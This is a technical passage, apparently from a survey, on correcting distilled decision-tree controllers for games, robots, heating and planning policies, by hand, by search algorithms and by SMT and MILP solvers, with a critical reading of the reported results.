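Comparing the Tucson tree before and after the corrections would help to settle this, but An and colleagues report only the performance of the finished trees. They also don't report how often the controller used the 88 corrected leaves. If it never reached them during the simulated month, the corrections didn't affect the measured energy savings or comfort.

The estimates of 94.6% and 95.1% come from predictions only one step ahead, and looking further ahead would generally give a different answer, although An and colleagues argue otherwise. Suppose a room passes through states A, B and C and then becomes too cold. A one-step check counts only C as a failure, even though all three states lead to a cold room within three steps. If each step independently had a 95% chance of keeping the room comfortable, the chance of staying comfortable for 20 steps, or five hours, would be only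 about 36%. Real failures probably cluster, so this is not an estimate for either building, but it shows how much the time span matters. An and colleagues also give no value for the manager's threshold, so neither estimate can be judged a pass or a fail.

The Tucson tree has 1,646 leaves, too many for anyone to read in full. The experts wrote the criteria and chose the replacement setpoint, and the computer found and edited the leaves. A much smaller tree might have worked about as well and been possible to read. Performance levelled off with about 100 training examples, which can produce at most 100 leaves, but the trees kept growing as An and colleagues added more examples.

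### How far ahead a proof can reach

The rule for cold rooms guarantees a sensible setpoint, but the room may still not warm up if the heater is too weak or a window is open. Any guarantee about the room's temperature requires a model of how that temperature changes.

Bastani and colleagues had an exact model of the simplified Pong. They had no such model of Atari Pong, so they could check robustness but not whether the tree always wins. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, they used a linear approximation of the physics to prove that a pole starting nearly upright stays up for the first ten of the 200 steps in a test run.

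*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) starts with a box that contains all possible starting states and cuts it along the borders between the tree's leaves, so that the tree chooses a single action for each piece. For each piece, it then calculates a new box that contains every state the piece could lead to, and repeats the process for the next step. A verdict of "safe" is a proof because the boxes cover every state the controller can reach, but they may also include states it can never reach, so a verdict of "unsafe" may be a false alarm. The number of boxes also grows over successive steps, especially with large trees, and the calculation can run out of memory.

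On the cart-pole task, this method verified an average of 63.8 safe steps for the original trees. König and colleagues then trained the trees further from states that led to violations, which raised the average to at least 92.7. They also applied the procedure to a task in which a car has to build up speed to leave a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, it turned unverified trees into ones that provably reach the goal within 200 steps.

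None of the cart-pole trees with a nearly perfect reward passed the check for all 200 steps, and the method could verify one of them for only 27 steps. Some of these failures may be false alarms, but a high reward doesn't mean a proof will succeed, even when the reward fully reflects the safety requirement.

### What the proof takes for granted

Such a proof shows that the controller meets the written specification if the environment behaves as the model assumes. The Pong proof assumes that the ball never loses speed and always moves at least 1 unit vertically per step. It doesn't apply to a slower ball, and the proof for the longer paddle doesn't apply to the original game.

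Mistakes in the specification are harder to notice because the controller can satisfy a faulty specification perfectly. They matter more when a computer also makes the edits, as in the heating study, because it may change leaves that were working properly to satisfy a rule that is too broad. An expert who reviewed the 88 leaves before accepting the changes could at least have asked which ones applied to empty rooms.

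A specification can also be too weak, as when the cart-pole tree met the height requirement but was unstable. To get a stable controller, Bastani and colleagues had to distil a new three-node tree from a classical control method designed for stability. They proved, using a polynomial approximation of the physics, that this tree brings the pole to rest from any state within 0.03 of the goal in every variable.

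## Edits made by hand in games and on robots

A formal check needs a written specification, but people often correct a controller because they saw it do something wrong. They were doing this long before anyone distilled neural networks, and the early work already dealt with the problem, discussed in the previous sections, of correcting one decision without spoiling others.

### Correcting an autopilot during the flight

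In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) recorded the actions of three people who each flew a simulated Cessna 150 along the same route 30 times. From these recordings, they used C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, to produce a controller for each of the aircraft's four controls, which were the elevators (which tilt the nose up or down), the ailerons (which roll the aircraft), the flaps and the throttle. The trees could fly the route, but they were hard to understand and handled variation badly.

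A few years later, Shiraz and Sammut, in *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples Using Ripple-down Rules and Machine learning*, let a person correct the autopilot as it flew. They used *ripple-down rules*, a method in which nobody rewrites an old rule. Each correction is an exception attached to the rule that went wrong, and each rule comes with a record of the situation that prompted it. A correction works as follows:

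1. The pilot watches the autopilot and pauses the simulator when the aircraft does something unwanted.
2. The screen shows which rule is in force for each control, along with the situation stored with that rule.
3. The system lists the differences between the stored situation and the present one.
4. The pilot picks one or more of these differences as the condition of a new rule, and sets the new action, with a slider if necessary.
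5. The system attaches the new rule, and the pilot runs the autopilot again.

One volunteer's elevator rules for the first stage of the flight raise the nose slightly when its angle is between 100 and 110, apparently in tenths of a degree. An exception lowers the nose instead when `y_feet`, which seems to be the altitude, exceeds 1,970.

The new condition always distinguishes the present situation from the stored one, so the exception can't apply to the stored situation, and the old rule still decides there. In a decision tree, this amounts to splitting a leaf, and the pilot can use the list of differences to help choose where to split it. Only the stored situation is protected, however, so the pilot still has to rerun the simulator after each change.

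Pilots could not always explain what the autopilot should have done, especially when they had to react quickly. In those parts of the flight, they could take over the controls, and a learning program derived extra rules from the recording.

Three postgraduate students of computer science, one of them Shiraz, tested the system. All three produced an autopilot that completed the route. The table adds up their figures for the seven stages of the flight:

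| Volunteer | Pauses | Rules added by hand | Rules learned from recordings | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 108 | 131 | 239 |
| B | 117 | 145 | 64 | 209 |
| C | 45 | 84 | 13 | 97 |

Each autopilot consists of 28 rule sets, one for each control in each stage, so volunteer C needed only three or four rules per set. Shiraz and Sammut explain that one volunteer tried to prepare for every possible state of the aircraft, while another only wanted to complete the route. Both volunteers' autopilots passed the test, which only required flying one fixed plan. The extra rules might have helped off the planned route.

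### What INTERPRETER gives an editor to work with

The best-known recent edits to distilled programs come from INTERPRETER, the method behind the Pong program. It fits ten trees one after another, adding 10,000 steps of play before each one, and converts the best tree into Python. This takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor. On the Atari games Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, some programs with only 16 nodes outscored the networks they were distilled from.

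Two of INTERPRETER's design choices affect what an editor can do: it allows tests on the difference between two inputs, and it drops inputs that never change. In Seaquest, dropping those inputs reduces the number of possible differences from 14,706 to 1,431. In some games, fitting ran out of memory without this step, and Kohler and colleagues recorded the result as a random score. Part of the measured benefit of dropping inputs therefore comes from being able to produce a program at all.

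Differences keep the programs short, but some of them have no obvious meaning. The Seaquest program contains this test:

```
if Player_0.prev_x - Submarine_0.prev_y <= 0.13:
```

The program subtracts an enemy submarine's earlier height from the player's earlier horizontal position. The difference is easy to calculate, but it is hard to say why the program should depend on it or what would happen if the threshold were 0.20.

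The other choice is to drop constant inputs, which works because the program can use fixed thresholds instead. In the game Kangaroo, for example, the ladders never move, so a threshold on the player's position can replace a ladder's coordinates. An editor who doesn't know this may find the number unexplained. The program would also go wrong if someone moved the ladders, and no input would be available to correct it.

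A distilled program can be awkward to edit even when it copies the original controller perfectly. Kohler and colleagues distilled an expert's rule for fertilising maize in a crop simulator. The rule applies doses of 27, 35 and 54 at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The distilled program made all the same decisions, but it contains no test on the number of days alone. Its tests subtract the days since planting, the grain weight, the biomass or a measure of growth from the nitrogen level. The program therefore has no 45 that someone could change to 50 to delay the second dose.

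### Seaquest: one line that overrides the rest

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. The instruction manual tells players to retrieve as many divers as they can, but the reward came from killing enemies. Kohler and colleagues corrected the resulting behaviour by adding a guard at the top of a 32-node program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
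```

The paper doesn't define `diver_0.x`, but it is presumably above zero only when the submarine is carrying a diver. When it is, the submarine heads for the surface. Once the submarine has delivered the diver, the condition no longer holds and the old program runs again.

The share of cases in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. Kohler and colleagues don't state the number of cases, but a share of 98.5% requires at least 65. An improvement this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

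The measure is less demanding than the manual, because saving one diver counts as a success. The guard sends the submarine up as soon as it has its first diver, instead of letting it collect several, and overrides the rest of the program. Of the original program's 13 return statements, 11 both steer and fire, but `"UP"` only steers, so a submarine with a diver on board goes straight up without shooting at or avoiding whatever is above it.

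This could reduce the game score in two ways. The submarine misses out on points for enemies it no longer shoots, which may be acceptable, since the reward led the program to neglect the divers. It may also collide with enemies more often, which would be a fault. The text of the paper gives the rescue rate but no game score for the edited program, so it is unclear how much the guard lowers the score. A safer version might return `"UPFIRE"`, an action the program already uses elsewhere, or let the old program handle any nearby shark.

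### Pong: a variable that worked only in training

The edit to the Pong program replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in one of its six conditional tests. That test matters only when `Ball.x` is at most 0.05, roughly when the ball is in the opponent's half. In ordinary play, either height works because the opponent follows the ball closely.

Kohler and colleagues also ran the program in a modified game called LazyEnemy, in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. `Enemy.y` then stays the same while the ball flies back, so as long as the program depends on its test of `Enemy.y`, it keeps choosing the same action wherever the ball goes. The program switches to testing the ball's position only when the ball crosses into the player's half, and by then the paddle may have moved a long way in the wrong direction.

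After the swap, the program no longer lost performance in LazyEnemy. Kohler and colleagues show this in a chart and describe it in the text, but the only Pong score they give as a number is 15.5 out of a possible 21, for the unedited program.

LazyEnemy is the more important test. In the ordinary game, the edited and unedited programs choose the same action nearly all the time, so playing more games would show little benefit from the edit. To find out whether a program relies on the wrong variable, an editor has to create a situation in which that variable differs from the right one, which usually requires suspecting the shortcut first. An earlier team that included Delfosse had already described this shortcut and removed it by hiding the opponent and retraining.

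The threshold of 0.25 could stay the same, probably because the program uses rescaled positions, in which a given number represents about the same height for both objects. If the inputs were on different scales, an editor who swapped a variable would also have to work out a new threshold.

### Tennis: a split that the algorithm missed

Tennis is harder than Pong because the player moves in two dimensions and can be on either side of the net. Kohler and colleagues distilled a separate 32-node program for each side, and one line of code selects between them by testing whether `player.y - enemy.y > 0`. The combined program did better than single programs of 32 and 64 nodes.

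The combined program has 16 leaves and 15 tests on each side, plus the test that joins them. That makes 32 leaves and 31 tests, the most a 64-node program can have, so the improvement didn't come from a larger program. CART, the fitting algorithm, could also have selected the joining test, since it is a difference between two inputs. But CART selects each test by its immediate benefit, and knowing the side of the court may not help much until later tests use it. A person who knows the game can see that the two sides need different strategies.

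This edit goes further than the other two because the researchers could not have made it by changing a line of the existing program. They had to divide the task and distil twice. It shows that a person's knowledge can improve a program's structure, but the work is closer to training a new copy than to correcting an old one.

### Finding the leaves that make a robot freeze

*XAI-N* (Roth, Liang and Manocha, 2021) applied the same idea to robot navigation, using trees much too big to read. The robot, a small wheeled Clearpath Jackal, has to reach a goal among obstacles and pedestrians. Software turns each scan from its laser scanner into a grid of 10 directions and 7 distances. The grids from three successive moments, the direction and distance of the goal, and the robot's last action give 213 inputs.

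A PPO network learned to drive in simulation, and a variant of VIPER distilled it into trees, one of which had 1,559 nodes. Roth and colleagues used a program to search these trees for faults rather than reading them. They described each fault in a form the program could search for and decided what the robot should do instead. The program then found the matching leaves and changed them.

One of the faults was freezing, in which the robot stops in front of an obstacle and never starts again. If nothing nearby moves, the inputs soon stop changing. The tree then arrives at the same leaf every time, and the robot stays where it is. The repair has three steps:

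1. Take each leaf whose action is to stop.
2. Use the tests on the path to the leaf to determine how many cells of the grid show movement. If there are few or none, mark the leaf.
3. Replace the stop with a turn on the spot, to the left if most of the obstacles are on the right, and otherwise to the right.

This requires no test runs because the tree contains all the information needed. In a tree with 621 nodes, of which 311 were leaves, the algorithm marked and changed 30. The robot froze in 28% of runs before the edit and in none afterwards. Roth and colleagues don't report the number of runs. Even if the robot didn't freeze in 100 runs, its true freezing rate could still be as high as about 3%.

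Many regions include both still and moving obstacles, and the algorithm can mark the leaves for these regions too. The edit may therefore remove some sensible stops, such as waiting for a pedestrian to pass. Turning on the spot is a fairly safe replacement because it is unlikely to cause a collision, but it could create a new loop, which only test runs can rule out. For example, the robot might turn left at one leaf until most of the obstacles are on its left, then reach another leaf that turns it right, and keep alternating without getting anywhere.

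### Tracing oscillation through recorded runs

A robot oscillates when it repeatedly turns left and right instead of driving smoothly around an obstacle. Each turn may be reasonable on its own, so checking one leaf at a time won't reveal the problem. Roth and colleagues ran the tree in simulation for 20 episodes and checked the last five actions at every step. Whenever those actions oscillated, their algorithm marked all the leaves that had produced them.

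The repair gives each marked leaf a slower version of its action. The algorithm can also split a leaf, so that the slower action applies only to the states in which the robot oscillated. In the reported experiment, however, Roth and colleagues used a setting that changes the whole leaf. It altered 11 leaves, with these results:

| | Network | Tree before the edit | Tree after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
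| Runs with oscillation | 100% | 95% | 6% |
| Average length of oscillation | 8.07 m | 1.73 m | 1.33 m |
| Runs that ended in a crash | 0% | 67% | 4% |
| Average reward per step | 0.226 | −0.276 | 0.241 |

The network never crashed in these tests, but the tree distilled from it crashed in two-thirds of runs. An edit meant to fix a different fault then removed most of the crashes, probably because a slower robot has more time to react, though Roth and colleagues did not test this explanation separately. They describe the crashing problem as resolved, although the edited tree still crashed in 4% of runs.

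The edited tree did better on reward and smoothness than the network it came from, partly because it had more actions to choose from. The network had six, and the repair added four slower ones that copying the network could not have produced. The results include the length of the robot's path but not the time it took, so they don't show how much the slower driving delayed the robot.

### An edit to half of the tree

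Roth and colleagues also worked on a simulated warehouse task in which the robot follows a person and sometimes gets in the way. Their algorithm searched for leaves where the surroundings were mostly still and the robot was not moving forward. If the space in front was clear, the algorithm changed the leaf's action to driving forward. Otherwise, it changed the action to turning away from the side with more obstacles.

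The edit changed 381 leaves, 151 to driving forward and 230 to turning. The tree has 1,559 nodes, 780 of which are leaves, so the edit changed almost half of the controller's decisions. Average blocking fell from 0.7 to 0.0, but the figure's label doesn't make clear whether 0.7 means 0.7% or 70%. The average path nearly doubled in length, from 9.45 to 17.3.

Roth and colleagues present this as a trade-off that may be worthwhile when people work near the robot. A more precise definition of the fault might have reduced the sacrifice. The algorithm could not distinguish a person from a box because the grid shows only that something is there, so it changed the robot's behaviour around every still obstacle to correct its behaviour around one person. An editor would need a new input to separate the two cases.

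### Better distillation leaves less to correct

Roth, Liang and colleagues (2022) extended this work to rough outdoor ground in *MSVIPER* and changed the distillation procedure. They had in mind a developer who receives a trained controller but can't retrain it, perhaps because the training system or data are no longer available.

VIPER collected its examples in a single simulated setting. MSVIPER collects them in several, from easy to difficult, so the tree is trained on a greater variety of critical situations. For avoiding obstacles, MSVIPER produced a tree with 411 nodes and an average reward of 0.30 per step. VIPER's tree had 2,651 nodes and averaged 0.23, and the network averaged 0.29. Following a person remained difficult. MSVIPER's tree for that task had 1,681 nodes and scored 0.19, while the network scored 0.464.

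The better copies also needed fewer edits. To reduce oscillation indoors, the algorithm had to change 11 nodes in an MSVIPER tree, compared with 31 in a tree from the older procedure. Some trees did not freeze at all. This suggests trying a better distillation before editing, at least when the network and a simulator are still available.

For the outdoor robot, Roth and colleagues wanted to reduce *vibration*, the shaking of the robot as it drives over uneven ground. They measured it as

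V = sum over the last four time steps of γ^k (|roll rate| + |pitch rate|)

where k is the number of steps back in time and the two rates describe how fast the robot tips sideways and forwards or backwards. The discount γ gives less weight to older steps. They describe two ways of reducing it:

- Find every test on a roll or pitch rate and shift its threshold by a small amount, then measure the vibration and try other amounts. Editing a tree is quick, so a person can tune the value by trial and error.
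- Find the nodes whose regions cross the boundary of a chosen range of vibration, and give the leaves below them actions with slower driving or turning.

The first method is the simplest possible edit because it changes only one number. The second can affect many leaves because it gives every leaf below a marked node a new action.

### What the 95% and 17% refer to

Roth and colleagues summarise their results as reductions of up to 95% indoors and up to 17% outdoors. The individual results are as follows, with the reductions calculated from the values before and after each edit:

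| Fault | Nodes changed | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing, indoors | 12 of 319 | 100% | 5% | 95% |
| Oscillation, indoors | 11 of 1,429 | 96% | 6% | 94% |
| Vibration, outdoors | 1 of 17 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 9% |
| Oscillation, outdoors | 2 of 17 | 0.092 | 0.076 | 17% |

The 17% reduction is therefore in oscillation, while vibration fell by only about 9%. The tree size given for the vibration test may also be a misprint. Roth and colleagues calculate each edit's improvement relative to the share of nodes it changed, and their figure for vibration would fit a tree of about 99 nodes, not 17 nodes.

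The 95% figure comes from a tree that froze in every trial, so almost any change to its stopping rules would have helped. According to the researchers, the tree seems to have been produced by the older procedure, not by MSVIPER. The indoor oscillation result closely resembles the one from the year before, which also involved 11 changes and a drop from 95% to 6%. The two papers may describe the same tree, so it would be risky to count them as independent confirmations.

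The physical tests are hard to assess because Roth and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran for either project. The oscillation results in *XAI-N* come from a simulated arrangement of obstacles that none of the controllers had been trained on, though the team also drove a real Jackal among pedestrians. For *MSVIPER*, they ran the indoor trees on a Jackal and a Turtlebot in a laboratory with furniture and people walking around, and the outdoor trees on a Clearpath Husky. They report that the indoor robots froze and oscillated less after the edits and that the Husky drove more smoothly, but it is unclear whether the percentages in *MSVIPER* include any physical trials. The tests show that an edited tree can control a real robot, but they don't provide a measured failure rate.

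### Editors who already knew the answer

A main argument for readable programs is that people can notice faults in them. These demonstrations hardly test that, because the researchers knew about most of the faults beforehand. Delfosse and others had already described the Pong shortcut and the missing reward in Seaquest. Freezing was a familiar problem in robot navigation, and Roth and colleagues picked a tree with a lot of oscillation to demonstrate the repair.

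An edit is much easier to make when the editor already knows about the flaw. Someone who has heard about the shortcut will look for `Enemy.y` in the Pong program straight away, while another reader might think using it is sensible, since knowing where an opponent is often helps. The researchers also wrote all the edits themselves. The 19 machine-learning practitioners in INTERPRETER's survey rated programs instead of correcting them.

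Published demonstrations also tend to leave out the faults that are hard to fix. Kohler and colleagues noticed that their Kangaroo program fights monkeys for points instead of climbing up to rescue the young kangaroo, much the same problem as in Seaquest, but they describe no edit for it. A single guard would probably not be enough, because the player has to find a way up several ladders, and INTERPRETER drops the ladders' coordinates, among other inputs.

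The volunteers in the flight simulator worked under more realistic conditions. Two of the three had not built the system, and they had to notice each mistake themselves while the aircraft was flying. Correcting a controller can take far more than one well-chosen line. The volunteers needed 45 to 117 pauses for a single route, though they started with almost no rules, which is harder than repairing a controller that mostly works.

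## Repairs computed by a solver

The volunteers who corrected the autopilot had to notice that a manoeuvre was wrong and then work out which condition and action would fix it. Noticing the error is usually easier. In 2018, a robotics group published a method for repairing hand-written controllers in which a person points to a few wrong decisions and a solver finds a small change to the program that corrects them. In later work on learned policies, a computer also finds the wrong decisions.

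### Marking a wrong decision on a soccer robot

Holtz, Guha and Biswas (2018), in *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT*, repaired robot state machines, which are programs made up of several small controllers, or modes, and a set of if-else rules that switch between them. A soccer robot, for example, has modes for going to a still ball, intercepting one rolling away, catching one coming closer, and kicking.

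People wrote these programs by hand, so no neural network was involved. But the switching rules look much like a small tree program, and their thresholds are hard to set because they depend on things like the friction of the carpet. The method, SRTR, changes only these numbers. It works as follows:

1. The robot runs and records its sensor readings, variables and current mode at every time step.
2. A person replays the recording, picks a moment when the robot was in the wrong mode, and selects the right one.
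3. SRTR inserts the recorded readings into the switching rules, so that the adjustable numbers are the only unknowns.
4. Z3, the solver that Bastani and colleagues used for Pong, looks for new values.

In the paper's example, the robot has reached the ball but does not kick it. The person marks time step 5 and selects "Kick". With the readings from that moment, the rule becomes:

```
if pi/60 < aimMargin and 50 < maxDist and 40 < 0.5 * maxDist and 5 > 2 + kickTimeout:
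    return "KICK"
else: return "GOTO"
```

The current values are π/50 for `aimMargin`, 80 for `maxDist` and 2 for `kickTimeout`. The third of the four tests fails because 40 is not less than 0.5 × 80, and the other three hold. The solver raises `maxDist` to 80.5 and leaves the other numbers alone. Any value above 80 would work, so this isn't the smallest possible change. The person had to know that the robot should have kicked, but not which number was responsible.

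The 0.5 in the third test is the sine of a fourth adjustable number, a viewing angle. Z3 can't solve for a number inside a sine, so SRTR keeps the angle fixed even if the angle is wrong. Holtz, Guha and Biswas (2020), in *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair*, also tried dReal, a solver that can handle sines. But dReal could not handle contradictory corrections, and it took about 250 seconds on average for 40 corrections, compared with less than 0.03 seconds for Z3.

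Corrections can contradict each other because people make mistakes or because no setting of the numbers satisfies them all. SRTR therefore lets the solver ignore a correction at a price. It minimises

w₁ + w₂ + … + |δ₁| + |δ₂| + …

where each δ is the change to one number, and each w is 0 if the repair satisfies that correction and a fixed penalty H if it does not. In the example H is 1, so a change of 0.5 is worth making. If the robot had needed `maxDist` to rise by 2, it would have been cheaper to leave the mistake in place. The sum also mixes units: a change of 1 in a distance costs as much as a change of 1 radian, or 57 degrees, in an angle. Holtz and colleagues found that success rates were generally better when the solver put satisfying the corrections ahead of keeping the changes small.

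### How far a few corrections reach

Holtz and colleagues compared SRTR with a domain expert who had 30 minutes to adjust the same numbers by hand, with full access to the code and a simulator. The table shows success rates in simulation, including a car-overtaking task from the 2020 paper:

| Program | Adjustable numbers | Corrections | At the start | Expert | SRTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer attacker | 12 | 2 | 42% | 44% | 89% |
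| Soccer deflector (one-touch passes) | 5 | 3 | 1% | 65% | 80% |
| Docking with a charger | 9 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Overtaking slower cars | 5 | 2 | 50.4% | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Each program faced at least 5,000 test situations, and the attacker faced 57,600. Two corrections were enough to improve the attacker's behaviour across most of the field because one threshold applies in many situations. In a separate test, an exhaustive search over six of the attacker's numbers also reached 89%, but it took 1,300 hours of processor time, while SRTR took 10 milliseconds. Those times exclude the time a person spent finding and marking the corrections, which Holtz and colleagues don't report.

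They also tested the attacker on a real robot, with 90 attempts from 18 ball positions. With the parameter values that had worked in simulation, it scored about 25% of the time. Three corrections raised this to 73%, and two more to about 85%. A more complex attacker, which the group had tuned extensively for the RoboCup 2017 competition, scored about 75%.

The improvement from 25% to 73% is far too large to be chance. The lead over the competition program is about nine goals in 90 attempts, which could be chance. The competition program also has extra modes for special situations that did not come up in these tests. The corrections came from recordings of the same series of tests, so the result shows that SRTR can adapt a robot to a particular field, but it is weaker evidence of how well the robot would do from new positions.

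SRTR assumes the program has the right rules with the wrong numbers. It can't add a missing test or mode. *Structural Drift Repair in Decision Trees via Bayesian Model-Based Diagnosis* (Zelinger and Kalech, 2026) addresses that harder problem for classification trees, where a change in the data can make several tests wrong at once or require a different tree structure.

### Protecting the decisions that were right

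Some mistakes, such as kicking too early, are harder to mark because the recording contains no moment when kicking would have been right. The person can tell the solver that the robot should not have kicked when it did, but the robot then usually kicks one time step later.

The 2020 version of SRTR deals with this by restarting the simulation from the moment of the early kick, with kicking disabled, until the person indicates that the robot should kick. In one test this produced 26 moments when the robot must not kick and one when it must. The attacker's success rate developed as follows:

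| Instructions to the solver | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (the attacker kicks too early) | 78.5% |
| Don't kick at one moment | 78.6% |
| 26 moments not to kick, one to kick | 78.3% |
| The same 27, but change only one chosen part of the rule | 82.4% |
| The same 27, plus 20 successful kicks to preserve | 82.6% |

With the 27 corrections alone, the repair improved play in some parts of the field and made it worse in others. It became useful only after the person also limited what the solver could change or gave it examples of decisions that should stay the same. Successful kicks can serve as these examples, and they are easy to collect because any good run contains them.

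When corrections conflict, the 2020 version can offer several repairs that each satisfy a different subset. For one set of ten corrections, it found three repairs that raised the success rate from about 30% to between 80% and 85%. The repair with the lowest overall success rate favoured shots from near the goal, and a team might still prefer it, so someone has to choose among the options.

### Finding the decision to blame

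A learned policy may make thousands of wrong decisions, too many for a person to mark by hand. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, by Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, automates the marking. The paper carries an AAAI 2026 copyright notice, but a seminar reading list posted by Vinzent (2026), a member of the same research group, gives its venue as the RIPL 2025 workshop.

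The policies have to reach a goal without ever entering a failed state, such as a crash. The starting state varies, and actions can have more than one outcome, as when a truck brakes on an icy road. Most of the decisions in a failed run may have been fine. For example, a car might stop correctly at 17 red lights before it drives too fast and crashes.

Cascioli and colleagues look for the decision that caused the failure. They call a state *safe* if some policy could avoid failure from there with certainty, and they define a *fault* as an action the policy takes in a safe state that can lead to an unsafe one. Under this definition, the policy isn't at fault for failures that nothing could have prevented. *Debugging a Policy*, an earlier paper on testing, applied the same principle to bugs in general.

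The debugging loop has four steps:

1. **Fuzzing.** Run the policy many times, steering the random outcomes towards failure, and keep the runs that fail.
2. **Fault analysis.** Find the faults in those runs and add them to a list.
3. **Repair.** Change the policy as little as possible so that it no longer takes any of the listed actions in the listed states. Then go back to step 1.
4. **Verification.** When fuzzing finds no new faults, try to prove that the policy is safe. If the verifier finds a run that fails, go back to step 2 with that run.

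The first two steps come from *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, by Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues. Deciding whether a state is safe is itself computationally demanding, because it concerns every policy that could take over from that state. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain found that the best existing algorithm can take exponential time in the number of states, and they developed one that avoids this.

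### Repairing a sum of trees

The policies in this work are *tree ensembles*, which are groups of decision trees. Each leaf stores a score for every action. A state leads to one leaf in each tree, and the policy adds up the scores from those leaves and picks the action with the highest total. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, by Schubert and Höller, gives an example with three trees. One action scores 6, 5 and 1, and the other scores 1, 8 and 5, so the second is chosen by 14 to 12.

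Cascioli and colleagues distilled their ensembles from neural networks by behaviour cloning, using 1,000 recorded runs of each network. Each ensemble had 20 trees with at most five tests on any path, so it could have up to 640 leaves. This kind of repair doesn't require anyone to read the program. A person could follow a single decision by adding up 20 scores, but could hardly tell how one score affects decisions across all the states that use it.

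The repair changes only the scores. Let ν(l, a) be the old score of action a in leaf l, and ν′(l, a) the new one. The solver minimises the total change,

sum over all leaves l and actions a of |ν′(l, a) − ν(l, a)|

under one condition for each fault, in which the policy takes action a in state s:

sum of ν′(l, a) over the leaves of s < the largest such sum for any other available action

The faulty action must therefore rank below at least one alternative. The solver can choose which one, so the problem includes yes-or-no choices as well as ordinary numbers. This makes it a *mixed-integer linear program*, a standard type of problem. Cascioli and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi for it. Only leaves that a faulty state reaches can matter, and each faulty state reaches one leaf per tree.

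The condition does not require the winning alternative to be safe. If the new action is also a fault, the loop has to find it in a later round and add it to the list.

### Two repairs with the same cost

A small example with two trees and two actions, a and b, shows how such a repair spreads. The first state reaches a leaf with the scores (a 3, b 1) in one tree and a leaf with (a 1, b 2) in the other. Action a wins by 4 to 3, but it is a fault. The second state shares the first of these leaves and reaches a leaf with (a 2, b 3.5) in the other tree, so a wins there by 5 to 4.5. Here are two ways to remove the fault:

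| Repair | Total change | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | a wins, 4 to 3 | a wins, 5 to 4.5 |
| Lower a by 1.1 in the shared leaf | 1.1 | b wins, 3 to 2.9 | b wins, 4.5 to 3.9 |
| Lower a by 1.1 in the first state's other leaf | 1.1 | b wins, 3 to 2.9 | a wins, 5 to 4.5 |

Both repairs have the same objective value, so the action in the second state depends on which one the solver returns. The first repair removes an undiscovered fault if a is also wrong in that state, but introduces a fault if a was right.

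The choice is clearer if the second state is also on the list of faults. Lowering a in the shared leaf still adds 1.1 to the solver's objective and corrects both states, while separate changes would add about 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7. A long list of similar faults therefore pushes the solver towards shared leaves, and these repairs are more likely to cover similar faults not on the list.

The optimisation of Cascioli and colleagues has no conditions that require good decisions to stay the same. It protects them only indirectly, by keeping the changes to the scores small, and in the example a change of 1.1 is enough to flip a decision that nobody had complained about. Requiring *a* to still win in the second state would rule out the first repair without raising the objective value, much as the 20 successful kicks did for the soccer robot.

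### When the solver has to add a tree

Sometimes no change to the scores can remove every fault. This happens, for example, when two states reach the same leaf in every tree, only actions a and b are available, and a is a fault in one state while b is a fault in the other. The two states always have the same totals, so the policy makes the same choice in both, and that choice is a fault in one of them.

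In this case, Gurobi can report a minimal set of conditions that contradict one another. The repair algorithm fits a new tree that sends the states that gave rise to those conditions to different leaves. All scores in the new tree start at zero, so adding it doesn't change any decision at first. The solver then runs again and can also adjust the new scores.

### What the theorems guarantee

For a fixed list of faults, Cascioli and colleagues prove that any solution the solver finds gives a new policy that avoids them all, and that adding enough trees makes a solution possible.

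They also prove that the loop of fuzzing, analysis and repair eventually removes every fault, assuming a finite number of states, unlimited time and memory, a fuzzer that could produce any possible run, and an analysis that finds every fault in a run. Unlike the general search-and-repair procedure described earlier, which may never finish, this loop must finish because a repaired fault stays on the list and there are only finitely many pairs of states and actions to add.

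If, in addition, every starting state is safe and the verifier always reaches an answer, the loop ends with a policy that is proved safe. If some starting states are unsafe, the verifier may keep returning a run that was bound to fail from its first state and contains no fault to repair. None of the guarantees about the loop hold when states are continuous, as they are in most robots.

The theorems don't cover whether the policy still reaches its goal. A truck that never moves would satisfy them, because it cannot drive off the end of the road.

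### Results on planning tasks

Cascioli and colleagues compared their repair with a simple alternative called *penalty trees*. For each fault, they added a tree that checks whether the current state is exactly the faulty one and, if so, gives the faulty action a large negative score. Each tree works like a guard for a single state, so the fix can't spread to other states. Both methods used the same list of faults.

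In the table, "unsafe" is the share of starting states from which the policy can fail, and "goal" is the share of runs that reach the goal. The researchers measured both on 10,000 starting states they had not used for debugging, where that many were available.

| Task | Unsafe: before | Repaired | Penalty trees | Goal: before | Repaired | Penalty trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga, 5 jigs | 100% | 0% | 100% | 69.4% | 100% | 88.3% |
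| Truck on a one-way line | 100% | 1.2% | 95.3% | 0% | 98.8% | 4.7% |
| Following a car | 22.4% | 0% | 22.4% | 77.6% | 100% | 77.6% |
| Truck on an icy two-way line | 100% | 0% | 99.2% | 17.2% | 13.8% | 17.2% |
| Transport | 2.3% | 0% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blocksworld CI | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 92.0% | 77.7% | 92.8% |
| Blocksworld CA | 1.3% | 0% | 0.9% | 91.8% | 37.3% | 92.7% |

In Beluga, which is based on a logistics problem at Airbus, aircraft parts arrive by plane on frames called jigs and have to reach the factory in a different order. The policy fails if it moves parts on and off the storage racks too often. It could fail from every starting state before the repair and from none afterwards. The policy also reached the goal more often, because a run that fails ends before it can reach the goal.

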